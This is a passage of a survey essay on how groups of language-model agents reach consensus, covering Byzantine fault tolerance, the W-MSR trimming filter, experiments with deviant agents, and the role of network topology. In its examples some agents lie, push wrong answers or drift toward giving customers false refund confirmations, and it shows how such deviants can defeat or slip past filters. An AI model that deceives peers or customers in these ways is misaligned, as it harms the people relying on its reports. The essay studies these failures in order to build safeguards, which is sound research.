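| Dhayalkar | Popular myths, with peers giving percentages | Rejected the myths |
| Fukushima | Climate claims, with peers giving short arguments | Affirmed the claims, true or false |
| El and colleagues | Mathematics problems with two options | Corrected more wrong majorities than they spoiled right ones, but drifted towards one answer position |
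| Choi and colleagues | Seven standard benchmarks | Did worse after debating than when they voted first |

The choice of claims could explain why the first two disagree. A model has probably read many times that people use more than 10 percent of their brains. Fukushima looked for claims on which the model was nearly undecided, where a habit of affirming shows more easily. The prompts may matter too. When Fukushima added a persona and an inbox to the bare question, the thresholds of claims that had seemed neutral spread widely.

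The flat averages that Choi and colleagues report don't rule out leanings either. If agents drift towards the right answer on some questions and away from it on others, the benchmark average can stay the same even though nearly every group shifts. Multiple-choice questions also don't give agents a statement to affirm.

It is harder to explain why talking improved majority answers for El and colleagues but not for Choi and colleagues. El and colleagues kept only questions on which the agents' answers varied a lot. They told the agents to answer from intuition without working anything out, but required their messages to include a reason. Talking may therefore have let the agents do some of the reasoning that the prompt had forbidden them to do alone. Running the same questions with and without that restriction would test this and show whether talking still helps agents that can reason before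 they answer.

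## The view that deviant agents should be filtered out by algorithm

The theories described so far take the members' update rule as given and predict how the group will behave. Some computer scientists instead assume that a few members will malfunction, perhaps in the worst possible way, and look for an update rule that lets the others agree anyway. They have proved theorems with exact conditions, which researchers have recently begun to test on language models.

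### Three generals and one traitor

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), presented a result they had proved two years earlier as a story about an army besieging a city. A commanding general sends the lieutenants an order by messenger, either to attack or to retreat. Any of the generals may be a traitor, including the commander. A solution has to meet two conditions:

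- *Agreement*: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- *Validity*: if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

Three generals cannot meet both conditions if one of them is a traitor. Say the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports an order to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal, and validity requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. If the commander is the traitor and sent two different orders, Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages and so must attack too. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the order to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do different things, which violates agreement.

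The result extends to larger groups. If a method let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could each simulate f of them and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible. A group with f traitors therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about such algorithms are unusually likely to be wrong, and refer readers to their earlier paper for a rigorous proof.

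Four generals can cope with one traitor among them. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority of the three reports they now have. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two true reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor and sends conflicting orders, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three reports, so they reach the same decision.

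The bound of 3f + 1 depends on the traitor's ability to misreport what someone else said. Lamport and colleagues show that with unforgeable signatures, the problem can be solved for any number of traitors. Software agents can easily sign their messages, or post them where everyone sees the same text. This stops an agent from telling different things to different colleagues, but not from telling them all the same wrong thing.

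### Discarding the extremes

Many groups need to agree on a number instead of choosing between two orders. Accepting approximate agreement does not reduce the share of members who must be loyal. Lamport and colleagues show that generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another still need more than two-thirds of them to be loyal.

In 1986, Danny Dolev and colleagues proposed a simple method for groups in which everyone hears everyone: ignore the most extreme numbers before averaging. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, worked out when a version of it succeeds in networks where agents read only some of the others. Their algorithm is called W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. It has one setting, F, which is the number of deviant agents the group should be able to tolerate. In every round, each normal agent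 does the following:

1. It sorts the opinions it has received.
2. Among those higher than its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. Among those lower than its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It moves to a weighted average of its own opinion and the ones that remain.

For example, if F is 1 and an agent at 0.3 hears 0.2, 0.25, 0.35, 0.4 and 1.0, it discards 0.2 and 1.0. With equal weights, it moves to the average of 0.25, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4, which is 0.325. Averaging all six values would have moved it to about 0.417.

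The agent does not need to know which of its sources are deviant. If it keeps a deviant opinion higher than its own, it must have discarded F opinions at least as high. At most F of its sources are deviant and it has kept one of them, so at least one of the discarded opinions came from a normal agent, and the deviant opinion it kept is no higher than that one. The same holds at the low end, so the normal agents' opinions always stay within the range they started in. This is true on any network, whether or not the agents end up agreeing.

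Within that range, a deviant can still influence the result. When four agents start at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, all read one another's values and use the filter with F = 1, they settle at 0.35. If a fifth agent joins and always stays at 0.5, the four settle at about 0.41.

LeBlanc and colleagues compared the filter with plain averaging in a simulated network of 14 agents, in which the best-connected agent was deviant. Under plain averaging, the deviant agent prevented agreement and drew the others' values outside their starting range. With the filter, the others agreed on a value inside that range.

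### How many links the filter needs

Agents who discard opinions may discard too many to ever agree. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight agents in two groups of four, where each agent reads everyone in its own group and two members of the other. If one group starts at 0.2, the other starts at 0.8, and F is 2, every agent discards both opinions it reads from the other group and never moves. This happens even though no agent is deviant and disconnecting the network would require removing five agents. The lasting split resembles those that bounded confidence produces, although this filter discards opinions by rank rather than distance.

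None of these agents has enough sources outside its own group. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping subgroups, at least one contains an agent that reads r or more agents outside its own subgroup. A stricter version, (r, s)-robustness, requires more such agents. For any two non-overlapping subgroups, either every member of one subgroup must read at least r agents outside it, or at least s members of the two combined must each read at least r agents outside their own subgroup.

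Robustness produces agreement by repeatedly drawing agents away from the extremes. Agents with opinions near the top of the range form one subgroup, and those near the bottom form another. If a normal agent in either subgroup reads F + 1 agents outside it, the filter keeps at least one of their opinions, which pulls the agent towards the middle. This repeats until one subgroup has no normal agents left, so the range must shrink.

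The exact conditions depend on what the deviants can do. The last column follows from a result of LeBlanc and colleagues on complete networks.

| Deviant agents | When W-MSR guarantees agreement | Smallest group if everyone reads everyone |
|---|---|---|
| At most F in the whole group, each sending all its readers the same message | If and only if the network is (F+1, F+1)-robust | 2F + 1 |
| At most F in the whole group, free to send different readers different messages | If and only if the network among the normal agents is (F+1)-robust | 3F + 1 |
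| At most F among the sources of any normal agent, each sending all its readers the same message | If the network is (2F+1)-robust, and never unless it is (F+1)-robust | 2F + 1 |

The second row gives the same bound as the Byzantine generals problem. The first row applies to agents that post to a shared channel, so a fully connected team of seven such agents could tolerate three deviants instead of two.

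Checking a large network for robustness is hard, because one has to examine every pair of subgroups, and LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient method. Keeping a network robust as it grows is easier. A team that meets the condition in the first row still meets it if each newcomer reads at least 2F + 1 existing members.

In *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022) used the proof assistant Coq to verify the correctness of W-MSR, including its necessary and sufficient conditions.

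### Whether language-model agents agree without a filter

The theorems guarantee agreement among agents that follow the prescribed rule, but agents that are simply told to agree may do much worse. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (March 2026), Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer it. In every round, the agents proposed numbers, gave reasons and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two-thirds voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the honest agents then held the same number, one that an honest agent had started with.

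With no deviants, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Groups running on Qwen3-14B succeeded 67.4% of the time, and groups running on the smaller Qwen3-8B succeeded 15.8% of the time. Success fell from 46.6% for groups of four to 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Removing a warning that deviants might be present raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 59.1% to 75.4%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four deviants to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. A single deviant made success rare. The groups mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on a bad number. For a company, a team that stalls is usually a smaller problem than one that confidently agrees on a mistake, because somebody will notice the stall.

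Both models are small, and more capable ones seem to agree more easily. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) cites an earlier finding that groups running on Llama-3-70B stopped reaching consensus at about 50 members, while groups running on more capable models still reached it at about 1,000. Conflicting preferences make agreement harder. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents running on open models preferred different outcomes. When they could talk only to their neighbours, agents on most models formed groups no larger than those formed by agents moving at random.

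### Adding the filter

Anand and Pappas tested whether the classical filter helps in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (June 2026). Fifteen honest agents, running on the very small Llama-3.2-3B, again had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. The deviants tried to pull some honest agents toward higher numbers and others toward lower ones. Before an honest agent saw the proposals, software removed the highest and lowest, taking as many from each end as there were deviants.

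When all agents could read one another, agreement rose to about 100%. In one set of ten trials per condition, groups without the filter agreed 10% of the time with two deviants and 30% of the time with four, while groups with the filter agreed every time. Giving unfiltered groups more rounds did not reliably help. The filter kept working even with more deviants than the theory allows. This is consistent with the theory, which implies only that some deviants could defeat the filter in that case. The deviants in this test proposed numbers near the ends of the scale, which the filter removes most easily.

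Anand and Pappas also tried a filter that removed six proposals from each end of the list when there were actually zero, two or four deviants. The agents agreed in every trial, so the group did not need to know the exact number of deviants. But the filter also raised agreement from 60% to 100% when there were no deviants. It left each agent with only two or three proposals from the middle of the list, and agents who all read nearly the same numbers are almost certain to agree. Part of the benefit therefore comes from simplifying the task, not from protection against deviants.

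On a dense network where not every agent read every other, groups with up to four deviants (the most the theory allows there) agreed most of the time even without the filter, so the filter added little.

These experiments counted a run as a success if the honest agents ended on the same number, whatever it was. The theorem also guarantees that this number lies within the range of their starting opinions, because its agents take an average, which always lies between the numbers averaged. Dhayalkar found that language models' new opinions often fall outside the range of the ones they have just read. Filtering what a model reads does not control what it writes next, so a developer who wants the guarantee must use software to calculate the new opinion or to reject any that falls outside the range.

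### Filtering answers by quality

Answers to most questions cannot be sorted from low to high. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, May 2026) replaces sorting with a judgement of quality. In its method, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent answers the question, then scores its own answer and its neighbours' for correctness. Among the neighbours' answers that score below its own, it discards up to F of the lowest. It discards none from the top, since a high score is no reason to reject an answer. It then revises its own answer using those that remain.

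They compared this with an earlier method that relies on the confidence agents report in their own answers. Each group had seven members. In the first three rows of the table, four ran on a stronger model, two ran on a weaker one, and one was a deviant that gave poor answers and claimed complete confidence. In the last row, there were three deviants and no weak agents. The figures show accuracy before and after six rounds in groups where every agent read all the others.

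| Questions and stronger model | Strong agents, reported confidence | Strong agents, Self-Anchored Consensus | Weak agents, Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% | 42% → 55% |
| Commonsense questions, GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% | 77% → 80% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% | 67% → 72% |
| HMMT-25 mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% | None in the group |

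The filter clearly limits the damage, but the strong agents may have been better off not talking at all, because in three of the four rows they ended up slightly less accurate than they began. On the HMMT problems, all four strong agents were right every time before the discussion, so a majority vote of the seven agents would also have been right every time. The weak agents gained from the discussion.

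Lee and colleagues prove that on an (F+1)-robust network, any answer that an agent keeps will score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The agent assigns the scores itself, so the guarantee depends on how well it judges answers. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong.

Other designs separate the judges from the agents they judge. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, have some agents write answers and others score them on five criteria, such as whether an answer contradicts known facts. The software then takes the geometric median of each answer's scores, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A minority of dishonest judges can move this point only a limited distance. *RoPoLL* (2026) recommends the same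 median for panels of language-model judges, partly because it does not require an estimate of how many judges are unreliable, although most must still be reliable.

### When the right answer is outside the range

Keeping agents within the range of their starting opinions is a safeguard when they have all measured the same thing, but it can keep them from the right answer when each knows a different part of it. Suppose four agents all know that a shift normally needs 10 workers, and each also knows of a different extra job, requiring 1, 2, 3 or 4 more. They start with estimates of 11, 12, 13 and 14, but the right answer is 20, which no method that keeps them between 11 and 14 can reach.

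Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, tested tasks like this on six models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families. In the simpler task, a group succeeded if its median estimate for each of three roles was within one worker of the right answer and its members' estimates were within one worker of each other. Groups succeeded in 220 of 240 runs when members could explain their estimates, and in 8 when they exchanged only the numbers.

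None of these groups used a filter, but W-MSR would have discarded the explanations that changed the results, because it passes on only numbers. The results also suggest that more capable models can agree when they have reasons to exchange, even though Gao never asked them to. In a harder task, where six agents had to notice a duplicated contract and a cancelled one, members who explained themselves ended up within one worker of each other in only 42% of runs.

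### Whether a filter can protect values

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, argue that developers should treat unsafe AI systems as Byzantine agents. Instead of relying on one model, a developer would run at least 3f + 1 and act only on what enough of them agree on. They cite the Space Shuttle, whose four flight computers could outvote one that disagreed.

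A filter could contain a single deviant billing agent. Suppose each agent has a value between 0 and 1, where 0 means always putting honesty with customers first and 1 means always putting closed cases first, and the developers want 0.2. Eleven agents start at 0.2, and one stays fixed at 0.9. Under plain averaging, the fixed agent would eventually pull the other eleven to 0.9. With W-MSR and F = 1, they stay at 0.2.

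If nine of the twelve agents instead drift to 0.8 while three stay at 0.2, then with F = 3 the nine discard the opinions of the three faithful agents and stay where they are. The three gradually move to 0.8. Plain averaging would have left the group at 0.65, so the filter makes the result worse. No other setting would rescue the group, because the theorems don't cover a deviant majority. Agents that all run on one model could plausibly drift together like this.

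deVadoss and Artzt recognise that identical modules may fail together, and recommend models with different designs and training data. This probably helps, but Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies share many errors.

A more basic difficulty is that the guarantee compares the result with the agents' own opinions. Lamport and colleagues wanted to prevent a few traitors from causing a bad plan, but did not try to define what makes a plan bad. They reasoned that traitors could swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan could be called bad. A value deviation, however, is a departure from what the developers intended, which the agents' opinions do not determine. If the developers can express their intention as a number, they can compare each agent with it directly, which would also catch a drift that all the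 agents share. A filter seems most useful when they can't do this but have good reason to trust most of the agents.

The method also needs values in a form that software can compare, and a single scale is rarely enough. Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, give an example that can be read as three agents dividing their concern among honesty, speed and courtesy. Each agent gives two-thirds of its concern to a different priority and a sixth to each of the other two, and a fourth agent is faulty. If the group filters each priority separately, it may agree on a sixth for all three. These shares add up to only a half, so the result is not a possible division of concern and cannot be a compromise between the three agents.

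One can avoid this by requiring the result to be a weighted average of the normal agents' complete lists of priorities. Vaidya and Garg prove that a group in which everyone can message everyone then needs at least (d + 1)f + 1 members, or 3f + 1 if that is larger, to reach exact agreement on d independent quantities despite f deviants. With ten priorities, a group needs 12 agents to tolerate one deviant and 34 to tolerate three.

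Agents usually express their values in words, which are even harder to filter. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) converted agents' written reasons into points in a space, with similar meanings close together. Honest agents' reasons were so spread out that the paper calls a guarantee of staying within their range "close to vacuous". A stricter output format reduced this spread about twentyfold. Scoring the answers, as Lee and colleagues do, would not solve the problem for values either, because an agent that has come to favour quick confirmations will probably give high scores to other agents that favour them too.

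The number of deviants may also change while the group is working. Anand and Pappas found that overestimating it did no harm, but in a fully connected group the estimate, F, has to stay below half the members. One bad note in a shared memory store could influence many agents at once and push the number of deviants above any limit the developers chose.

A filter also can't distinguish a deviant agent from one that has information the others lack. If eleven billing agents assume that a refund has arrived and a twelfth has checked and found that it hasn't, W-MSR would discard the twelfth agent's opinion because it is the outlier.

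Some of these difficulties disappear if the company filters actions instead of values, because nobody has to give honesty a numerical score. deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing the modules' outputs to a common set of decisions and carrying one out only when enough modules approve. Four billing agents could each check the bank's records separately, and the company would tell a customer that a refund had gone through only if three of them had found it there. But if three of the four had stopped looking refunds up, they would still approve the false confirmation and it would go out.

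## Whether the communication network changes what language-model agents conclude

In most of the theories covered so far, the network strongly affects the outcome. It sets the influence weights in DeGroot's model, and in other models it determines how many early opinions a late agent sees or how soon a group abandons a promising option. Mossel and Tamuz state that whether averaging agents learn the truth depends on the network's topology, and that a certain kind of egalitarian network is enough for them to learn it. Dhayalkar, however, measured how individual language models revise their opinions and concludes that a designer choosing between networks "is adjusting a variable that hardly matters".

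The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because many experiments on language models tested the network under conditions where the theories predict it will have little effect.

### What an average over many groups can hide

Dhayalkar put 12 agents on a complete network, a ring, a star and a small-world network, which has mostly local links and a few long shortcuts. On false claims, changing the network moved a model's final average credence by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. Part of that 0.82 is due to very weak models, but even the five models with at least 4 billion parameters differed by up to 0.65. Dhayalkar also simulated 10,000 agents on 27 networks. By themselves, the networks' density and algebraic connectivity, which measures how hard it is to cut a network into pieces, explained none of the variation in the final average.

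DeGroot's model predicts much the same. Suppose every agent's starting opinion has the expected value m, wherever the agent sits. The group's expected final opinion is then

v₁m + … + vₙm = m

because the influence weights add up to 1. What the network changes is how far a single group strays from m. If the starting opinions are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2, the final opinions of 12-agent groups have a standard deviation of about 0.06 on a complete network. On a star whose centre behaves like the coordinator described earlier, it is about 0.10. An average over many groups therefore hides the harm that concentrated influence does.

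Dhayalkar also assigned the agents their starting opinions, so they had no private evidence to pool. The experiment didn't vary how much agents read, because each agent read one neighbour per round on every network.

The result is still good evidence that a strong leaning in the model can outweigh the network's influence. Under the rule in which agents average and then move a fraction κ of the way to the model's favoured point, the part of the outcome that depends on the network is multiplied by (1 − κ) every round. After 30 rounds, 21% of it remains if κ is 5%, and 86% if κ is 0.5%. The network should therefore matter most in short discussions of questions on which the model has hardly any leaning.

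### Debates that became cheaper but hardly more accurate

Sparse networks appeal to developers partly because they require fewer messages. Gou and Liu (2026) point out in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* that n agents who all read one another exchange n(n − 1) messages per round, while agents who each read k others exchange nk. If each agent reads two others, eight agents exchange 16 messages instead of 56, and a hundred agents exchange 200 instead of 9,900.

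*Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024) reported that sparse debates were at least as accurate as fully connected ones and used much less computation. It also found that putting stronger models in the better-connected positions helped.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Multi-Agent Intelligence Through the Lens of Small-World Networks*, compared four networks of eight GPT-4o-mini agents on science questions and school mathematics. Accuracy was nearly the same on the small-world network as on the best of the others. A network whose links were redrawn at random every round had the highest accuracy and the lowest cost on several tasks. The small-world groups moved towards consensus more smoothly, but the evidence for this comes only from the mathematics problems, and smoother convergence doesn't make the answer more accurate.

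In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (September 2026), the same team, Wang, Li and colleagues, tested whether it is worth choosing peers cleverly. They had eight GPT-4o-mini agents read two peers each, and varied only how the software picked the peers and when it stopped the debate. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, from school mathematics to graduate-level science. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

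| How the software chose each agent's two peers | Rounds | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same two neighbours on a ring | 14 | 76.3% | 57,300 |
| One fixed neighbour and one random agent | 14 | 77.1% | 57,500 |
| Two random agents, redrawn every round | 14 | 76.9% | 57,400 |
| Links learned from practice questions | 14 | 76.3% | 57,600 |
| Two random agents, redrawn every round | 3 | 77.3% | 12,400 |

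The first four rows differ by less than one percentage point, and repeated runs of a single method often varied by more than that on a single benchmark. The 78% reduction in cost in the last row comes from stopping early, not from changing who reads whom. The later rounds may even reduce accuracy. With the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna, accuracy on the graduate-level questions was 58.7% after three rounds and 54.7% after fourteen.

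So the benefit of sparse links in these debates is that they reduce computation. This is only weak evidence against the theories, because agents that run on one model and read the same question have no separate information to share. Choi and colleagues' finding that a vote usually beats a debate is consistent with this explanation.

### Beliefs that need several supporters

The network has a clearer effect when an agent needs to hear a claim from several others before accepting it, which sociologists call complex contagion. For example, 30 agents might form a ring in which each is linked to the two nearest agents on each side and accepts a claim once two of those four contacts do. If two adjacent agents believe the claim, the agents next to the pair are linked to both of them and accept it too, and the claim spreads around the whole ring. If each agent has four random contacts instead, on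 average only 0.4 of the other 28 agents are linked to both believers, so the claim usually doesn't spread.

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, looked for a network effect among 30 language-model agents. The claims were predictions that no model could look up, such as tomorrow's temperature in Boston. They first tested agents individually, telling each one how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim and asking whether it accepted the claim too. The chance of acceptance rose in an S-shaped curve as more peers accepted, and the number of peers needed depended on the claim and its source. One plausible temperature prediction needed acceptance by three expert peers or about nine unreliable ones.

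They then placed a few initial believers in networks with the same average number of links. Some of these networks were clustered, meaning that an agent's contacts were often linked to each other.

| Model and claim | Agents who believed at the end, clustered network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, temperature | 67% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B, temperature | 83% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, commuting time | 62% | 48% |

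Banerjee and Moghaddas chose claims near the tipping point, where identical groups sometimes all accepted a claim and sometimes mostly declined it. Almost all agents accept a much more plausible claim and almost none accept a much less plausible one, so the network has little effect on the outcome in either case.

In a second experiment, agents who never stopped believing a claim were added to the group, then gradually withdrawn. Once the group had reached consensus, it stayed there even after the last of these agents had gone. The least plausible claims took the most pressure to establish, but groups that accepted them held on to them just as firmly. If larger models behave the same way, a network that once lets a group settle on a false belief could do lasting harm, even if it is rewired the next day.

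The threshold in these results came partly from the standard prompt, which told each agent that it tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, unless the claim is clearly false. Agents with a highly sceptical persona never accepted a claim, however many peers did.

The effect of clustering was much weaker in a study that mixed different models. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) ran 2,560 simulations in which 48 agents judged medical statements, such as that terbutaline treats asthma. In every round, each agent read how many of its neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure. Some groups contained only copies of Llama 3.1 8B, while others also included specialist models of the same size, further trained on fields such as medicine and chemistry.

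With specialists in the group, the share of agents holding the most common answer rose by 19 percentage points on random networks and by 17 on small-world ones. Adding specialists changed this growth in agreement by 1.41 standard deviations, while the network changed it by at most 0.25. The specialist groups started out less unanimous, so they had more room to converge. But Savcisens and colleagues could also reproduce the course of agreement slightly better from the share of each answer in the whole population than from the answers of each agent's neighbours.

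This is evidence that clustering matters little when agents have different knowledge. It is weaker evidence about the effect of concentrated influence, because neither kind of network has dominant hubs, and about whether agents reach the truth, because the study mainly measured agreement.

### Who occupies the best-connected positions

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) published *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* in the same month as Dhayalkar's study, whose title says nearly the opposite. Their agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same word from two options, neither of which is correct. They simulated up to 100,000 agents using recorded response probabilities from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, instead of running the models live.

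The two studies mostly agree on how the network affects which word wins. Passaro and colleagues examined 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, and in 40 of them the same word won most of the time on every network. Agreement took up to twelve times as long on the sparsest network. That network also let Llama agents reach consensus on a word pair that left them permanently divided when every agent could meet every other. They reached consensus only if they kept the same neighbours, which suggests that small local agreements had to form first.

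The network mattered much more when some agents never changed their word. Passaro and colleagues started from a population that had settled on one word and added committed agents who always said the other. On a network with strong hubs, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn the consensus was 2.6% if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest links.

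These three figures are nearly equal when converted to shares of the places in conversations. The best-connected 2.5% of agents had 55 links on average, compared with 8.6 for the whole population. If every link is equally likely to be in use, committed agents who make up 2.6% of the population and sit at the hubs take about 16% of the places. The least-connected agents have four or five links each, so it takes 35% of the population to fill about the same share. On a network with weaker hubs, the same calculation gives about 13% in all three cases. Hubs seem to matter here because they take part in more conversations, much as influence in DeGroot's model can be proportional to an agent's number of contacts.

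A misleading hub also did the most damage in Liu and colleagues' tests, where groups followed it if they read only a few messages but usually didn't if they read more. The harm from a dishonest source also depends on the listener. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but it could identify the liar by comparing overlapping reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Better models may therefore need less protection from a misleading hub, though this test had only one listener and no network.

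### When each agent holds part of the answer

A network should matter most when agents have different information, as in Liu and colleagues' HiddenBench tests. Psychologists call such tasks hidden profiles, which *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) defines as tasks where no member has enough facts to reach the right decision alone, but the group has enough when members pool their facts.

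In a test Anthropic ran in August 2026, four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. Each agent held facts that no other agent had, while the facts all four held favoured the wrong option. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups must have failed at sharing or using their facts rather than at judging them.

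Anthropic didn't vary the network, but more links probably wouldn't have helped its four agents, who were already in one discussion. Links do little good if nobody shares the decisive fact. In the human studies that Anthropic uses for comparison, people either don't mention what only they know or don't press the point once the others agree. Gao's agents likewise succeeded when they could explain their estimates and almost always failed when they exchanged only numbers.

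Too few links can still make success impossible. Suppose eight agents each hold one clue to a problem that requires all eight. They pass on everything they know, and the debate stops at round three, after two exchanges of messages. On a ring, each agent ends up with at most five clues. If each agent hears from two random peers in each exchange, it ends up with about six on average. On a complete network, every agent has all eight after one exchange. The short, sparse debate that worked well on ordinary benchmarks would therefore fail here, however capable the agents were.

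*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) gave gpt-oss-120b agents a search game modelled on Mason and Watts's hunt for oil. Networks with shorter paths raised the agents' total earnings over the game, because good finds spread sooner, but did not change their earnings in the final round. The agents copied their neighbours far more often than people do. One sentence in the prompt about how to begin changed the group's earnings by more than three times the largest difference between networks.

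Instructions don't always have such an effect. When Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game, it told some of them to work under a chief executive and others to fill prescribed roles. Neither made much difference, and all the games were bad. But this was a weak test of topology because every agent could still use the same forum.

### Choosing a network

If all the agents run on one model and have the same information, the evidence supports having each agent read only a few peers' messages and ending the discussion early. It does not justify using software that learns which agents to connect. A developer should also check whether a plain vote does as well, since voting needs no links between agents.

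If the agents hold different facts, the network has to let every fact reach whoever decides. For a small team, the simplest way is to let every agent read every other agent's messages. A larger team can use fewer links but needs more rounds of communication, which also cost the company money.

The case against hubs is strongest where agents read little and somebody could take over a central position. Where a job needs a coordinator, the calculation from Passaro and colleagues' figures suggests limiting the coordinator's share of the conversation and checking that agent more often than the others. The effect of clustering is less certain. It could slow the loss of a good practice or help a bad one take hold, and the only direct evidence comes from two small models given a suggestive prompt.

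None of these experiments varied the network, the distribution of information and how strongly the model leans toward an answer together. An experiment that did could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would first test single agents to find questions on which the model leans strongly toward one answer and questions on which it hardly leans at all. They would then run groups of 12 agents on a complete network, a ring and a star, either giving every agent all the clues or dividing the clues among them. In half of the groups, one agent, placed at the centre of the star or anywhere on the other two networks, would insist on a wrong answer.

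Every agent would need to read the same amount of text per round, so that the effect of extra reading isn't mistaken for an effect of density. The groups would also need at least six rounds of messages, because a clue has to cross six links to reach the far side of the ring. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% takes about 390 groups per condition, roughly the number Anthropic ran for each model.

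If Dhayalkar's conclusion holds generally, the star network should do about as well as the ring even when the clues are scattered and the central agent is wrong. If concentrated influence works among language models as it does in DeGroot's model, the star should do much worse in those groups, especially on questions where the model doesn't already strongly favour one answer.

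## Whether theorems about truth apply to values

Researchers could score each group in the network experiments because the questions had right answers. The billing agents also have to decide how much weight to give closing a case relative to being honest with the customer, and no answer key lists a correct weight. Part of social learning theory applies to such a weight unchanged, but the rest applies only if a correct weight exists.

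### Which results depend on a right answer

In Golub and Jackson's model, the truth enters only through the agents' starting opinions, each of which is the true value plus noise with mean zero. The update rule doesn't refer to the true value, and neither do the formulas for influence weights and speed of convergence. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues credits DeGroot with showing that beliefs converge, and Golub and Jackson with later adding a true value for them to converge on. As Golub and Jackson note, the same equations can also describe people who only want to match the behaviour of those around them, and so have no question to answer. *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (2018) makes a similar point about a different rule, under which agents can update "even if the true state of the world does not exist".

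Suppose agent i's starting value has expectation mᵢ. If the errors are independent and influence is spread out, a large group will end close to the sum of the m's weighted by influence. Spreading influence therefore makes the outcome predictable, but the outcome is right only if the m's are centred on the right value.

| Theory | What holds for any quantity | What holds only if there is a right answer |
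|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Whether and how fast agents agree, and who has how much influence | A wise crowd approaches the truth |
| Repeated counting | A source that reaches agents by several routes gains weight | The extra weight makes the group less accurate |
| Bounded confidence | How many clusters form | Some clusters are closer to the truth than others |
| Filtering | Normal agents stay within their starting range | Staying in that range keeps them near the truth |
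| Information cascades | Almost nothing | Agents copy because earlier choices are evidence |
| Two-armed bandit | Almost nothing | Agents change their minds when results come in |

In the last two theories, agents behave as they do because there is a right answer to find. A diner copies earlier diners because their choice of restaurant is evidence about the food. If they chose it for its quiet tables and the diner doesn't mind noise, their choice gives the diner no reason to follow them. Agents might still copy one another out of conformity, but the cascade formulas would not describe that copying.

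### What the developers intended

The developers' intention is a fact about them, whether or not moral facts exist. Suppose they want the agents to put a weight of 0.2 on closing cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training conveys this imperfectly, so each agent starts with a noisy copy of the intended weight. A large group should be able to recover that weight, just as one can recover a temperature from many thermometers.

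Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* gives some support to this idea. Jury theorems are results about how often a majority vote is right. The first, Condorcet's in 1785, shows that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches one as the group grows. Critics object that political choices have no correct answer, but Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that this may depend on the question. British voters asked whether they prefer to stay in the European Union report a preference, but if asked whether membership is better for the country, they seem to make a judgement that could be mistaken. *Jury Theorems* also describes a view on which the correct answer is whatever the majority wants. Condorcet's theorem then applies directly if people vote on their beliefs about what the majority wants.

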